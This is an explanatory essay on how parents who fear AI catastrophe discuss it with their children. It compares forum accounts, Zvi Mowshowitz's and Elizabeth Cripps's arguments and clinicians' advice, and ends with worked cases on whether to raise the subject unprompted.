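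Another parent of young children had decided not to change much, but thought adults should stop asking, "What do you want to be when you grow up?" One of Wise's friends similarly said that children shouldn't build their self-image around a career when careers may disappear. That is sensible, but a child who knows that their parents fear AI could conclude that they won't grow up if nobody ever mentions it. Adults could instead ask, "What would you like to do when you're big?", which still assumes the child will grow up but doesn't assume they will have a career.

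A third reply shows a risk of passing speculative reasoning on to children. The writer suggested getting children used to the idea of having only one child themselves, in case humans run short of money or energy in the distant future. The suggested explanation for a family of three included the line "grown ups make mistakes too", which could easily lead the youngest child to think she was the mistake. Another member objected that the argument rested on too many assumptions, which is a good reason not to teach it to a six-year-old.

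The parent of a six-month-old, who was far too young to ask about AI, instead tried to teach him nothing. Everyone remarked on how calm the baby was, and the parent believed he had picked this up from the adults, who had become calm themselves. He may have, since parents can pass on fear and presumably calm as well, but some babies are naturally calm.

Members of the community find it hard to reassure even each other. When the forum post *You will be OK* appeared, some readers objected that nobody could honestly say so with confidence. The author conceded that a title with "most likely" in it would have been more accurate, and one reader preferred "act like you will be OK". A parent who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not can honestly tell a teenager to act like they will be OK, because that is advice about how to live rather than a prediction, but a five-year-old would probably not understand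 the difference.

### Growing up with it at home

Children in these families can learn about AI catastrophe without anyone deciding to tell them. They may overhear a call, read a headline over a parent's shoulder, or hear dinner guests compare estimates of how likely it is.

In *I'm an A.I. developer. Here's how I'm raising my son* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), a father who builds AI systems, mostly from home, describes his four-year-old bursting into his office and asking, "Daddy, who is that man?" The boy had seen a lifelike AI avatar on the screen. The father doesn't work on AI safety and the avatar was harmless, but a boy of that age could just as easily walk in on a video about extinction. He might also ask about something other than what his father feared he had noticed, so it would be worth finding out what he saw before explaining anything.

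Parents who work in AI safety may find it hard to hide the subject from their children. A seven-year-old who knows that her mother "helps make AI safe" can work out that somebody thinks AI is dangerous. One advantage is that she knows someone working on the problem, whereas most parents can only tell their children that such people exist. The risk is that she will believe everything depends on her mother and be frightened when her mother comes home discouraged. Her mother might say, "Lots of people work on this with me. It isn't all up to me, and none of it is up to you." Like the earlier wording, this is an untested illustration.

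Children also notice what the family does. In the replies to Wise, one parent wants to leave the children money and social status, in case people can no longer get ahead by working. Another member recommends keeping a hundred dollars' worth of rice and beans, despite putting the chance of AI killing billions at under 1%. Some parents, including Wise, keep their children away from chatbots. Wise worries that a child could fall in love with one. Another parent's eight-year-old happily uses ChatGPT as a maths tutor.

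Parents need to explain each of these choices in a way a child can understand, and they can usually give a true, ordinary reason. Another member of the forum stores food mainly because of storms, so a parent in that household can say, "In case the power goes out." That answer would be misleading if the parent had bought the rice only because of AI. If a child asks why they are going on holiday in term time, a parent can say, "Because I want to do more fun things with you while you're young." If the child then asks whether it has anything to do with AI, a parent who has Wise's reasons should say that it does, a little, and that they would enjoy the trip anyway.

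Some choices, such as no longer saving for a child's education, are harder to explain gently. A teenager who discovers that her parents have stopped saving will learn more about their expectations than she would from any conversation. Parents who have done this should tell their child before she finds out, and should consider whether she would agree with the decision. Wise fears failing her children if the future turns out to be normal, which is a good reason to keep saving.

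### How the practices compare with clinical advice

| What these parents describe | What clinicians advise | How well the two fit |
|---|---|---|
| Wise says little and talks about extinction when a child is interested. | Answer what the child asked and don't volunteer upsetting details. | Well, provided the parent also asks what the child has heard elsewhere. |
| A father answers a question about extinction with a logical joke. | Acknowledge the feeling, then give a simple and honest answer. | Badly, unless a real answer follows. |
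| One parent would present the dangers as scary stories. | Use simple, honest language, and correct misunderstandings. | Partly. A story suits a young child, who may not realise that some of it is real. |
| Wise keeps her children in school, with their friends, and makes time for fun. | Protect sleep, family meals and hobbies. | Very well. |
| One couple concentrated on becoming calm themselves. | Deal with your own fear before you talk to the child. | Well, though an older child will need words too. |

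The parents' accounts also leave out much of what clinicians consider most important. None describes asking a frightened child what they had heard, telling the child that they could cope, or ending a long conversation, and none mentions a child who asked the same question every night. Perhaps these children were never frightened enough to need it. According to the forum comment, Wise's daughter checked for asteroids without seeming disturbed, and the parent there thought that learning about death had led to some tears at bedtime but few other obvious effects. But clinicians mostly see children who could not put their fears aside. A parent with an easygoing child can probably follow Wise's example, but one whose child already worries about everything has more to learn from the clinicians.

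Parents in the AI safety community may have one advantage over other parents. Those who have followed the debate for years can explain to a 15-year-old why one researcher fears an AI takeover and another dismisses the idea, though knowing so much also makes it tempting to talk for too long.

### Who is missing from these accounts

These accounts come from a handful of families, and the parents chose to write them. Most of those who replied to Wise are anonymous, and some don't have children. Parents who keep quiet may want to protect their children's privacy, so the shortage of accounts doesn't mean that families never talk about the subject. Nearly all of this writing dates from before September 2026, when other children became much more likely to bring it up.

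A few podcasts touch on what parents in the AI safety community tell their children. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who puts the probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), at 50% (*Living with a 50% P(Doom)*), discussed raising children with a high p(doom) on Steve Bannon's *War Room* in January 2026, according to the listing for his own show, *Doom Debates*. Journalists could ask more people directly, as Scientific American did for *What Do Climate Scientists Tell Their Kids about the Future?*, which has answers from six climate scientists with young or school-age children. Nobody seems to have published a similar set of answers from AI safety researchers.

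The children have said almost nothing in public. Wise's older children said they were glad to be alive, but they were answering their parents, and few children would tell their mother they wished she hadn't had them. The eight-year-old's complaint about the father's joke is more convincing because it wasn't what the father wanted to hear. In May 2026, the title of a Doom Debates livestream included "a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom)". Asking children that age what they think might happen reveals more about their fears than asking them for a probability.

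## Should parents raise the subject unprompted?

"Unprompted disclosure" here means raising the possibility of AI catastrophe with a child who hasn't asked about it. Parents who take the danger equally seriously disagree about whether to do this. A parent can wait for the child to bring it up without ever lying about AI. Nobody seems to have compared children whose parents told them with children whose parents waited, so parents have to rely on arguments and on what they know about their own child.

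### The case for waiting

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a parent who writes a newsletter about AI, considers whether parents should talk to their kids about the substantial chance that they won't get to grow up. He argues against a planned talk, even though he thinks AI will very likely wipe out everything of value unless people first solve some extremely difficult problems.

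He would not hide the risk of an AI catastrophe from his own children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he doesn't think it helps a child to hear "you may not get to grow up". A deliberate talk, like the one parents give about drugs, "is only going to distress them to no purpose". Parents warn children about drugs because the children will one day have to decide whether to take them, but a child has no similar decision to make about an AI catastrophe.

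His answer follows from his advice to adults that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even if they expect catastrophe fairly soon. A normal future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will find that stressful. He says living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for perhaps a month, and even the most alarming forecasts he had seen left more time than that. He therefore tells worried readers to keep saving and to have children if they want them. He also thinks a danger like nuclear war should radically change people's behaviour only if they can affect it, and very few children can.

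Asked whether it is cruel to explain the danger from AI to friends and relatives, Mowshowitz imagines a grandmother on her deathbed. He wouldn't lie to her if she asked whether there is a heaven, but he thinks it would be cruel to bring it up if she didn't ask and the question wasn't troubling her or affecting her decisions. He would also consider whether she would want to know.

But a dying woman has few decisions left, while a teenager may be about to make some of the biggest of her life. If parents apply his test to children, they should raise the subject with many 17-year-olds but not with most five-year-olds. He doesn't make that distinction himself.

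He also offers no evidence that a planned talk would distress children. It could, but classes on nuclear war don't seem to have made pupils more pessimistic.

One reader asked how and when Mowshowitz would present the danger to his children, if he wasn't going to hide it. The reader knew of no concrete policy and thought parents needed one. Mowshowitz doesn't appear to have answered. Another reader, who had no children, replied that every child learns about death and that any child might not get to grow up. This reader thought that, to a child, extinction isn't so different from nuclear war or even ordinary war, which many children have had to face. A parent in the same exchange hadn't discussed the danger from AI with their children, because the children hadn't asked.

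The comparison with death is some comfort, since most children cope with learning that they will die, but it is less help with timing. Parents rarely choose a day to explain death, because a grandparent or a pet dies and the child asks. AI catastrophe has no such occasion, so if parents wait for a prompt, it may come from something a classmate says. The comparison with nuclear war is not entirely reassuring either. Many parents in the 1980s presumably weren't trying to hide the threat from their children, but half of the young Californians in one survey had never talked with their parents about it.

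In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise, who says little about AI to her own children, recommends the post. A later commenter on the post, apparently Mowshowitz, wrote that he no longer endorsed quite everything in it, but that its core messages still seemed true and it needed an update for 2025. He doesn't seem to have published anything more specific about telling children.

### The case for speaking first

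An (2026), writing on a University of Iowa laboratory's website, describes finding a nine-year-old daughter's class assignment in her backpack, on the topic "Do you think Robots/AI will control the world one day?" The girl's answer included a sentence that began "The only way we can be saved is". An found the assignment in March 2026, six months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and apparently had not known about it. By the end of September the subject was on national television, in CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026).

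If a school-age child is going to hear about AI catastrophe anyway, a parent is usually a better source than a video. The parent can see whether the child is frightened, correct misunderstandings and stop when necessary. The first account a child hears may also affect how they interpret later ones, although nobody has tested this for the subject of AI.

This argument depends entirely on how likely the child is to hear about the subject elsewhere, so it is strong for a ten-year-old with a phone and weak for a four-year-old at nursery. Parents who doubt the warnings have just as much reason to raise the subject before their child sees videos about it.

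Older children have another claim to hear their parents' views, which would hold even if nobody else mentioned AI. A 17-year-old choosing between a long medical training and a job may want to know that her mother doubts the next ten years will be normal. Her mother may be wrong, but the daughter can't take that opinion into account unless she hears it. She has a right to be offered the conversation and is free to decline it, as some teenagers will.

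Another problem with waiting for a question is that children sometimes don't ask about the things that bother them most. A boy who has seen his parents stop talking about AI when he enters the room may decide that AI, like sex or money, is something the family doesn't discuss. His parents would then take his silence for a lack of interest.

### Does the argument about climate change carry over?

In *Being Good Parents Means Having Hard Conversations*, the philosopher Elizabeth Cripps argues that parents shouldn't stay silent about climate change, racism and sexism. She says parents can't be neutral, because children who don't get their values from their parents will get them from other people. When her daughter came home from school saying that blue was a boy's colour, Cripps told her there was no such thing. She later thought she should also have warned her daughter how often she would meet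 that kind of prejudice.

Cripps says that silence about such threats is dangerous rather than kind, and that pretending they aren't happening is a betrayal. She quotes the psychologist Susan Clayton, who says children whose parents avoid the subject "will still know it's a problem", conclude that their parents can't help with it, and lose confidence in them. Cripps also cites a 2020 survey of 2,000 children aged eight to 16 by a British children's news programme, in which four in ten didn't trust adults to tackle the state of the planet. That fits Clayton's warning, but children may also distrust adults because of what adults have done to the planet, however much their parents talk about it.

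Some of this applies to AI. Clayton's point holds for any child who already knows about the danger, and a child who never hears a parent's view will get one from classmates, advertisements or the chatbot itself. But several parts of the argument work less well:

- Cripps is writing about things that are happening now, so silence about them leaves out a fact. Silence about AI catastrophe leaves out a disputed forecast.
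- Some of the conversations she describes protect the child. Many Black parents in America warn their children about the police because the warning could save their lives. A warning about superintelligence doesn't make a child any safer.
- She wants parents to make children "part of the way forward", and small children can recycle bottles or turn off lights. They have no such job to do about AI.

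Cripps is gentle with the youngest children, and nothing in her advice supports telling a five-year-old that everyone might die. She says climate education in the early years is about the wonder of nature and "love and hugs". She adds simple jobs and protests at primary school, simplified science as children grow, and harder science and politics later still. Her daughters went on climate marches when they were small and chanted for climate justice on the bus afterwards. At five, one of them planned to build a machine that would take all the plastic out of the ocean, and she was excited rather than burdened.

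Neither Cripps nor Mowshowitz would hide the truth from a child who asks, and neither wants to spoil a young child's childhood. They differ mainly about what happens when a parent says nothing, and each is right about some children. Mowshowitz thinks the child carries on with a normal childhood, while Cripps thinks the child finds out anyway and feels alone with it.

### What professionals advise about going first

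In his Child Mind Institute guide to frightening news, Harold Koplewicz advises parents not to delay telling children about an event that will get wide coverage, because it is better for them to hear it from a parent. He also warns about upsetting details, but parents can follow both pieces of advice by breaking the news in a sentence and then waiting for questions.

This advice depends on the child's age and what the child is likely to come across. Cheryl Green, a child psychiatrist at Loma Linda, says it changes at about seven, when classmates become a source of frightening news, but starting school probably matters more than turning seven. A four-year-old whose older brother has a phone can also see things that a seven-year-old only child never has.

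General advice on talking to children about AI is also to start early. Marc Watkins, who researches AI in education at the University of Mississippi, told NPR (via Michigan Public) that parents should bring up AI at elementary-school age, before children meet it through friends. PBS News recommends the tween years. Both were discussing the AI products children use, not extinction. Parents can follow this advice without mentioning catastrophe, but it will at least make AI an ordinary subject at home.

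A conversation about AI catastrophe is harder to time than one about the news Koplewicz had in mind. After a shooting, parents know that most of the school will be talking about it the next day. Warnings about AI have continued since September, mostly without a single event that every child will hear about. The week of Coxon's resignation was an exception, and a parent of a ten-year-old had good reason to say something then. In a quieter month, it makes more sense to find out what the child knows.

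### Asking instead of telling

A parent can start the conversation without mentioning catastrophe by asking, "What have you heard about AI?" If the child says that a friend uses it to cheat at spelling, they can talk about that, and the child has learned nothing frightening. If the child says that AI is going to kill everyone, the child has raised the subject, and the parent can respond as they would to any direct question.

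The wording of a question matters because it can reveal what the parent meant to hold back. These examples are illustrative and untested.

| What the parent asks | What the child can learn from the question |
|---|---|
| "What have you heard about AI?" | Nothing frightening |
| "What do you think the world will be like when you're grown up?" | Nothing about AI, though the child may bring it up |
| "Has anyone at school said anything scary about AI?" | There may be something scary to hear |
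| "Have you seen those videos about AI killing everyone?" | The claim itself, and that other children are watching it |
| "Are you worried that AI will end the world?" | The claim, and that a parent thinks it might be worth worrying about |

The question about the future is close to the one that drew out children's fears of war in Sibylle Escalona's study.

An open question is also easy for parents who feel they know too little about AI. Levenstrong (2026), in *Half of Parents Have Said Nothing About AI*, thinks many parents are anxious about AI and put off talking until they understand it better. He cites a Barna poll in which only 17% of parents were actively trying to learn about the technology, so some could wait a long time. When adults do raise AI, he says, they nearly always talk about homework and cheating. A child who expects another lecture on cheating may answer "nothing" to end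 the conversation, so it helps to ask when no homework is due.

The method has other limits. A child may also say "nothing" out of embarrassment, or because they have noticed that the subject upsets their mother and want to spare her. A parent who suspects this can say, "If you ever hear something about AI that bothers you, you can tell me," without pressing further. Asking every week would suggest that the parent is waiting for bad news. A sharp 12-year-old may ask, "Why do you want to know?", so the parent needs a true answer ready, such as "There's been a lot about it in the news, and I wondered what people your age think."

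Parents can ask an open question while listening for something in particular, as teachers and doctors do every day. Some parents will feel that this is a little sly, but it is sly only if they deny having a reason for asking. The child can still ask anything and get an honest answer.

### Whose need is it?

Parents who feel an urge to tell a child about AI catastrophe have reason to ask where it comes from. After Molly Kinder read the warnings about extinction, she told Shammas that her "number one task" as a mother was to nurture her children and keep them alive. Most parents would recognise that instinct, but telling a four-year-old about AI doesn't keep her alive, and a frightened parent can easily mistake telling her for protecting her.

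Parents who raise the subject unprompted often want relief. Holding a frightening belief alone is hard, particularly when nobody else in the house shares it, and keeping it from a child can feel like lying even when the child hasn't asked. A parent can check whether this is the motive by telling another adult first and waiting a week. If the wish to tell the child has mostly gone, it was probably the parent who needed to talk. If the reason was that the child's classmates were sharing videos on the subject, talking to another adult won't remove it, and a week may be too long to wait.

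Other parents want an ally. A father whose wife thinks he is being ridiculous may hope that his daughter will take him seriously. A mother who campaigns against superintelligence may want her son beside her at a protest, partly because she is proud of him and partly because a child holding a placard is persuasive. Cripps took her daughters on climate marches and was glad when they went on chanting, so she probably wouldn't object to this in itself. But scientists agree about climate change, while AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe. A nine-year-old can't judge between Paul Christiano and Yann LeCun, and will usually side with the parent who campaigns.

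Recruiting may also fail with older children. Cripps describes a study of 52 teenage girls and their mothers talking about volunteering. The girls were less receptive when their mothers dominated or tried to control the conversation. Some of those mothers may have been domineering because their daughters had already stopped listening, but the result still seems plausible.

A selfish motive doesn't make it wrong for a parent to raise the subject. A father may bring it up because he is lonely, but his daughter may be 16 and want to know what he thinks. Keeping quiet can also be selfish, as when a parent calls it protecting the child but mainly dreads the conversation.

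### Four children

Parents should not raise AI catastrophe with a five-year-old girl who has heard nothing about it. She has no decision to make that depends on it, and she may well hear "might" as "will". They can still tell her that a chatbot is a machine and sometimes gets things wrong. This advice depends more on her lack of exposure than on her age, so it changes if her brother starts talking about killer robots in front of her.

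Reasonable parents could disagree about whether to take a child who can't read yet to a march against superintelligence. Some would leave her with her grandmother, because at the march she would see the signs and someone would read them to her. Others would take her and say, "We're asking the companies to be careful." She might just enjoy the chanting, but parents who take her can no longer count on keeping the subject from her, and they should be ready for questions on the way home.

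The second child is a ten-year-old boy whose classmates share videos about extinction. He has probably seen one already or soon will, so his parents should speak to him within a day or two, beginning with an open question. An, for example, could have started with the assignment from the backpack: "I found your piece about robots. What made you think of that answer?"

If the boy says he hasn't seen anything, his parents could drop the subject, since he may be one of the few who missed the videos. Or they could tell him unprompted, "Some people are sharing videos that say AI will kill everyone. Some experts do worry about that and others think it's wrong. If you see one, come and tell me." Telling him seems the better choice when his classmates are sharing the videos, though a parent whose son has no phone and is easily frightened could reasonably wait a little longer. Parents could also disagree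 about whether to add their own opinion. A parent who is very afraid should probably wait for him to ask for it, because he may notice their fear more than their words.

An anxious girl of 13 is the hardest of the four cases. Her parents may want to protect her by never mentioning AI, which is reasonable if she knows nothing about the warnings, but at 13 she probably does. She may also be reading forecasts alone at night, which is worse than talking about them. Her parents therefore need to find out whether AI already worries her, and they can do so with one open question in the daytime, perhaps on a half-hour walk. If it does worry her, the conversation is overdue. If it doesn't, they should drop the subject and not offer her an estimate she hasn't asked for.

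Some parents and therapists would object to keeping quiet with her in particular. If her parents would have told a calmer 13-year-old about the warnings, not telling her looks like accommodation, and she may take it as a sign that they think she can't cope. Others would answer that a child who already has several fears doesn't need practice with a new one, and that she will hear about AI soon enough. Both positions are defensible. If she is already seeing a therapist, her parents should ask the therapist before they decide.

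The last case is a 17-year-old boy whose mother works on AI risk. He is about to choose what to study, he can follow the arguments, and he can read what his mother's colleagues say in public. She should tell him what she thinks, if he wants to hear it. The approaching decision matters most because it gives the information a purpose, which is Mowshowitz's test. Her job makes silence especially strange, since he could reasonably ask why she warns strangers about something she has never discussed with him.

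She could begin, "You know what I work on, but I've never told you what I actually expect. Would you like to know?" If he says no, she can tell him he can ask later. If he says yes, Mowshowitz's advice to adults also suits him. Mowshowitz tells readers to work out their own predictions rather than adopt his view or anyone else's on a question that will shape their major decisions. He also tells them to stay ready for a normal future, which for a 17-year-old mostly means finishing school and choosing something to study that he would be glad of in 2040 if there has been no catastrophe.

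Parents in her position would differ over how much to tell a child. One might give her probability of catastrophe straight away, because her son could easily look up her colleagues' figures. Another might explain her reasons first and keep the number until he asks, so that he doesn't simply adopt it. They might also disagree about encouraging him to join the field. A mother who believes the work is urgent and her son is good at mathematics has a sincere reason to suggest it. But she also wants company, and he may find it hard to refuse a parent who says the world is at stake. She could introduce him to a colleague who will answer his questions and won't mind if he chooses a different field.
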